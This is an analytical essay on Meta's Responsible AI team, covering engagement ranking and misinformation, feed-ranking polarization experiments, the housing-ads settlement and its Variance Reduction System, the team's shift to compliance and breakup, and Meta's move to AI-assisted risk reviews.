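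The company gave Hao what it called a full list of its other integrity projects. She concluded that no team had a mandate to work on recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation.

That was too sweeping. Later in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress a large collection of internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on such documents to describe how data scientists on the integrity team had worked on this problem. One of their targets was a part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020.

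In an undated plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, employees proposed a month-long test of three measures in countries at risk of violence:

- slowing posts that were moving quickly through chains of reshares
- showing fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares
- removing the boost for expected resharing from all posts

The measures didn't depend on identifying individual false posts, so they were useful in countries that fact-checkers and moderation models covered poorly. Facebook had already reduced the distribution of deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

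Quiñonero Candela was right that other teams worked on ranking, but Hao was also right that there was a limit on what they could do. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing the downstream boost much more widely. She wrote afterward that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for "meaningful social interactions", the company's main measure of engagement in the feed. RAI couldn't stop a product team from doing anything, so it would have run into the same limit.

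### Does engagement ranking spread misinformation?

Hao last spoke to Quiñonero Candela a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. He told her that people often unfairly portrayed AI as "the culprit", since lies and hate speech would spread on Facebook without it. She asked whether the algorithms had really done nothing to change the problem. "Honest to God. I don't know," he said.

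According to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2023), Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, submitted her article for the record of a hearing on March 25, two weeks after its publication. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, repeated the "study after study" claim, which MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* traces to Hao. Dingell asked Zuckerberg whether he still believed that content more likely to break the rules received more engagement. He would not answer yes or no, and said that people might click on such content in the short term but that it was bad for the business over 10 or 20 years. He pointed out that Facebook had cut viral video viewing by about 50 million hours a day.

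The Haugen documents complicate that example. The cut was part of a 2018 news feed overhaul that Zuckerberg had said would sacrifice time spent on the site. Hagey and Horwitz report that the overhaul was also an attempt to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions. Under the internal point system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the users were. Before that adjustment, a post with 200 likes would be worth 200 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 angry but substantial comments would be worth 310. CBS News reports that people who commented to complain about a post would get more posts like it.

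Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Internal figures reported by Social Media Today suggest that people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a reshare of a reshare as in a typical photo or link. This correlation does not establish that the ranking change caused the difference, because false posts may attract resharing under any ranking system.

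Changes to the formula are better evidence of cause. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 the ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), when Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site didn't change. Together with the test on civic and health posts, this is good evidence that the way Facebook scored engagement increased the spread of misinformation. It is also evidence that not every remedy had to reduce engagement.

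Other internal studies tested group and page recommendations. A witness told the House January 6 Committee that Facebook researchers had created accounts with no friends and fairly centrist interests, then clicked on whatever the site offered and joined the groups it suggested. The accounts soon received extremist content. Real users have friends and ignore most suggestions, so these tests show that the recommendations could lead to extremist content, but not how many people reached it that way.

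It doesn't follow that Facebook should have switched ranking off. Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) reported that a researcher tried this on 0.05 percent of users in February 2018. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), engagement fell sharply and people hid 50 percent more posts, but Facebook earned more from ads. The researcher guessed that users were scrolling past more ads to find something interesting. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a presentation from the same year in which an employee agreed that people used ranked feeds more. But the employee argued that ranking also helped bad content travel farther, because it let people painlessly accumulate friends they didn't care about. Some colleagues disagreed.

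### Does it polarize people?

LeCun objected that polarization had risen in the United States before Facebook existed and had fallen in many countries that used Facebook just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio. This is a good argument against Facebook being the main cause, but its ranking could still make an existing division worse.

Researchers working with Meta tested this during the 2020 US election by giving a sample of users a chronological feed for three months. The results, published in *Science* in 2023, showed that these users were no less polarized than those who kept the ranked feed and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers' possible explanations include that three months may be too short and that users with a chronological feed still saw posts their friends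 had found through the ranking algorithm.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a different problem in *Science*. After the election, Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking to suppress false claims of voter fraud, and these had reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feeds. The experiment therefore didn't show that Facebook's normal ranking kept misinformation down. The criticism weakens the polarization finding less, because related experiments that limited reshares or posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

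More recent experiments have changed the ranking instead of removing it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to push polarizing posts down on X for ten days. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other shrank by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In another study, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between ranked and chronological feeds and found no change in partisan hostility.

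Stray and colleagues ran a larger test from September 2024 to February 2025, using an extension that altered people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another inserted news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

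Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. American polarization has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this equals roughly two and a half years of growth. On the study's broader index of polarization, the effect was a tiny 0.027 standard deviations. News knowledge and support for partisan violence didn't change, and participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X.

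These results support a weaker version of Hao's claim about polarization. Ranking can affect how hostile people feel toward the other party, but the measured effects are much smaller than her anonymous researcher implied. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its own ranking, because the change would also apply on phones and would change people's incentives about what to post.

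## How the team turned to legal compliance, shrank and was broken up

In June 2021, three months after Hao's article, Facebook organized its responsible AI work under five "pillars": privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. None of them dealt with the content that the ranking models spread. Facebook based the pillars mainly on principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and from experts who advised the European Commission.

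RAI had also begun to develop an impact assessment for AI products, which Facebook hoped would complement the reviews it already did before launches. The assessment might have given the team a regular place in decisions about new products. Meta's January 2023 progress report, signed by Esteban Arcaute as director of Responsible AI, doesn't mention the assessment.

The team's most visible output in these years was a set of system cards, which explain to users how a whole system works, such as the one that recommends posts on Instagram. Meta published 22 of them in the year to September 2023, according to its *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023). RAI was now working on ranking, but the cards only described how ranking worked and did not change it.

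### A new place in the company

Quiñonero Candela left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Schroepfer, who had asked him to start the team, handed the chief technology officer post to Andrew Bosworth. On June 2, 2022, Meta (2022) announced that Pesenti was leaving and that it would move most of the central AI organization he ran into other parts of the company.

The announcement said that a central organization had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. Meta therefore moved the AI teams that worked on recommendations, ads and user protection into its product engineering group. RAI, which studied those teams' models, went instead to Social Impact, a group that built tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms and had little connection to ranking or moderation.

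In September 2022 Meta also closed the separate Responsible Innovation team, which had helped product teams anticipate harms. According to a Wall Street Journal report that PC Gamer summarized, the team had more than 20 members, including ethicists, and had advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter matches by race. Taylor (2022) noted in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that a vice president had praised the team only a year earlier.

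### The housing-ads lawsuit

On June 21, 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms for delivering housing ads relied partly on characteristics the act protects, such as race and sex. As a result, the people who saw an ad differed from those the advertiser had made eligible to see it.

A court approved a settlement six days later. The civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The sum was trivial for Meta, but the company also had to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a system to correct the skew. The Justice Department said this was the first time Meta had been subject to court oversight for how it targeted and delivered ads.

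The lawsuit addressed a kind of skew that Fairness Flow could miss, as in Mike Cook's example of technology jobs. The new Variance Reduction System (VRS) checks who actually saw an ad.

It compares two sets of percentages. One is the demographic makeup of the eligible audience, which gives more weight to people who see more ads. The other is the makeup of the ad's impressions, meaning the times it appeared to someone. For each group, the system takes the gap between the two percentages, ignoring whether it is positive or negative:

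variance = ½ × the sum of the gaps for all groups

If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but receive 62 percent of the impressions, men receive 38 percent instead of 50. Both gaps are 12 points, so the variance is 12 percent. To match the eligible audience, 12 percent of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta reduces the variance. Each time an ad space comes up, the eligible ads compete in an auction. An ad's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score, and VRS can multiply the advertiser's bid. For example, an ad with an advertiser's bid of 4 and a quality score of 1 has a total bid of 5. To match a rival's total bid of 7, VRS would multiply the advertiser's bid by 1.5.

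A model that learns by trial and error determines when to adjust a bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the direction of the ad's latest variance, but not the user's sex or race. In a two-week test, a version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10 percent. The reduction was 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for estimated race.

RAI seems to have had only a supporting role in this. Timmaraju and colleagues thank the "Ads Fairness, Responsible AI, and Integrity teams" in their acknowledgments. VRS estimates race with the surname and ZIP code method that Rachad Alao, RAI's engineering director, and colleagues described in 2021. Arcaute's January 2023 report also includes the system among Meta's responsible AI efforts. There is no sign that RAI designed or ran the bidding model.

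### Targets and outside checks

In January 2023 the Justice Department (2023) sent the court the targets it had agreed with Meta. For housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, these were the minimum shares of ads that had to stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for sex | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| 5% for sex | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
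| 10% for estimated race | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% for estimated race | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Slightly lower targets applied when the count included ads with as few as 300 impressions.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. Its first report, in June 2023, found that Meta had exceeded the required targets and that Meta's figures differed from Guidehouse's own calculations by zero percent. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presented the report as an important step for fairness. A later Guidehouse report again found no difference.

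The perfect match confirmed that Meta had done the arithmetic correctly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and had limited means of checking them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the firm had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads. Meta had also proposed the firm and was paying it, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

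Imana and colleagues placed each of their own ads twice, once with VRS and once without, by declaring only one copy to be a housing ad. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, such as golf and a hair product, that they expected Meta to show mainly to certain groups.

Researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, with one ad in each pair using Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) and the other running without it. Half the pairs measured variance by race and half by sex. In the race tests, all 18 ads without VRS had a variance above 10 percent. With VRS, all 18 were below 10 percent and 15 were below 5 percent. In the tests for sex, 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5 percent without VRS, so there was less to correct.

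This is good evidence that the system changed who saw the ads, but weaker evidence of how closely the people who saw them matched the eligible audience. Meta doesn't publish that audience's makeup, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with VRS, which tends to make those same ads look close to the estimate.

For the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 percent more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. An advertiser with a fixed budget for apartment ads would therefore reach a more balanced but smaller audience.

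Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement itself. It counts impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also counts every ad equally, however many impressions the ad gets. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81 percent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that Meta did this, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it.

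### Compliance, with fewer people

In October 2023 Business Insider reported that RAI had become mainly a compliance team. One insider described its purpose as "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again", according to the summary in Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*. RAI had started in 2020 with 30 people and grown to nearly 40, then shrank to about 25 after the move to Social Impact and the staff cuts that followed. Meta was making mass layoffs, which Zuckerberg presented as a drive for efficiency, but it is unclear how many of RAI's staff lost their jobs and how many left or transferred.

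The insider was anonymous, but Pesenti confirmed the shift toward compliance on the record, saying it had begun in 2022 under Arcaute. He called it "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone had embraced it. Pesenti left Meta in June 2022, so he saw at most the beginning of the shift.

One argument for his view is that legal duties could give the team's specialists the leverage they had lacked since 2018, because Meta had to obey court orders, while product teams could decline to consult RAI. According to Hao, Schroepfer had expected Congress to regulate algorithmic discrimination. The housing case shows that an old law could already force the company to change an algorithm.

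A compliance team's agenda is limited by which harms are illegal. The Fair Housing Act covers who sees an ad for an apartment, but not whether Facebook recommends an extremist group. The team had begun free to study almost any effect of AI on society. The focus on bias had narrowed its work, and compliance narrowed it further.

Insiders also described "competing interests and competing for resources". Some were unhappy with how long the system cards had taken, though the delay is understandable if the team was losing people while it produced them.

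### The breakup

On November 18, 2023, The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was breaking up the team. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reports that the decision followed a series of shakeups. Most of the staff would join the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February, and some would go to AI infrastructure.

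In Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), a Meta spokesperson said the company wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of its core products and technologies. The spokesperson said those who joined generative AI would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta, and that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". An earlier Reuters story put the move in the context of Meta diverting more resources to generative AI.

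Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" in a response for the UK AI Safety Summit dated October 20, four weeks before the breakup. The team had already lost about a third of its people, so a government reading the sentence would have got the wrong idea of where the team was heading. The sentence may have been literally true, since Meta was still paying for the team.

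### Closer to which products?

Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta may have broken up the team because it didn't contribute enough to revenue, to redistribute its experts strategically, or for both reasons.

The argument for redistribution is plausible. RAI had always needed to persuade engineers who did not report to it, and a specialist inside a product team can raise a problem while colleagues are still designing a model. Schroepfer had also said that product teams should take over more of the work as a field matured.

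Meta sent most of the team to a nine-month-old group that worked on different problems. RAI had built its methods for moderation, recommendations and ads, and those systems still served billions of users. If Meta had wanted to put fairness specialists next to the engineers who ran those systems, it would presumably have sent most of the team there.

That group needed people who understood risk. Before releasing its language model Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta had employees, contractors and outside firms try to make it help with crimes or give unqualified medical advice. Meta also submitted the model to a public test at the DEFCON hacker convention. RAI's staff could help with these tests, but such tests do little to show whether a model that detects hate speech treats two groups of users equally.

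RAI had never been a strong independent check on Meta. It couldn't stop a launch, and it answered to the same executives as many of the engineers it advised. With the breakup, Meta lost a central group that could compare products, develop common methods and publish them. RAI's specialists now depended on the priorities of the teams they joined, and those teams kept changing. In May 2025 Meta divided its AI staff into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations to release features faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025).

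The ads system offers some evidence of how fairness work fared afterward. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad to three audiences. Without VRS, Black users were 60 to 65 percent of those who saw the ad. When the researchers declared it a housing ad, that share fell to 43 or 44 percent, close to their estimate for the eligible audience. When they declared it an employment or credit ad, the share was still 55 to 60 percent.

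This was a small test of one ad, and it can't show what RAI would have done if it had continued. Still, the company used the same technology to correct the skew much more thoroughly where a court was supervising it.

The settlement and the court's oversight of housing ads were due to end on June 27, 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded no substantive change to Meta's help page on housing, employment and financial ads between June 28 and August 1. The page doesn't cover VRS, so the lack of change isn't evidence that Meta is still running the system or meeting the old targets.

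### Risk reviews by AI

In 2025 Meta began shifting the risk assessment of new products and features from people to AI. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI wasn't suited to the task and that Meta was putting profit ahead of safety. They cited the company's record of releasing harmful products.

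In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product described the company's review process in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Meta has turned its Privacy Review into a company-wide Risk Review, which teams must complete before a product or feature reaches users. The company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in much of the paperwork, identifies the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases it makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Protti wants manual work to be a fallback.

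At that volume, automation helps because software can check every proposal against hundreds of privacy laws while engineers are still writing the code. The main risk is that experts will spend little time on cases the AI wrongly marks as routine. Protti writes that the results "are clear" but gives no figures for how many problems the AI misses or how often experts overrule it.

Risk Review has a regular role before launches, which RAI never secured. But Protti says its purpose is to find privacy, safety and security problems and make sure products comply with the law. In 2021 Facebook listed fairness among the core expectations that guided Privacy Review. Protti doesn't mention fairness or bias, so it is unclear whether product teams must still test for them when no law requires it.
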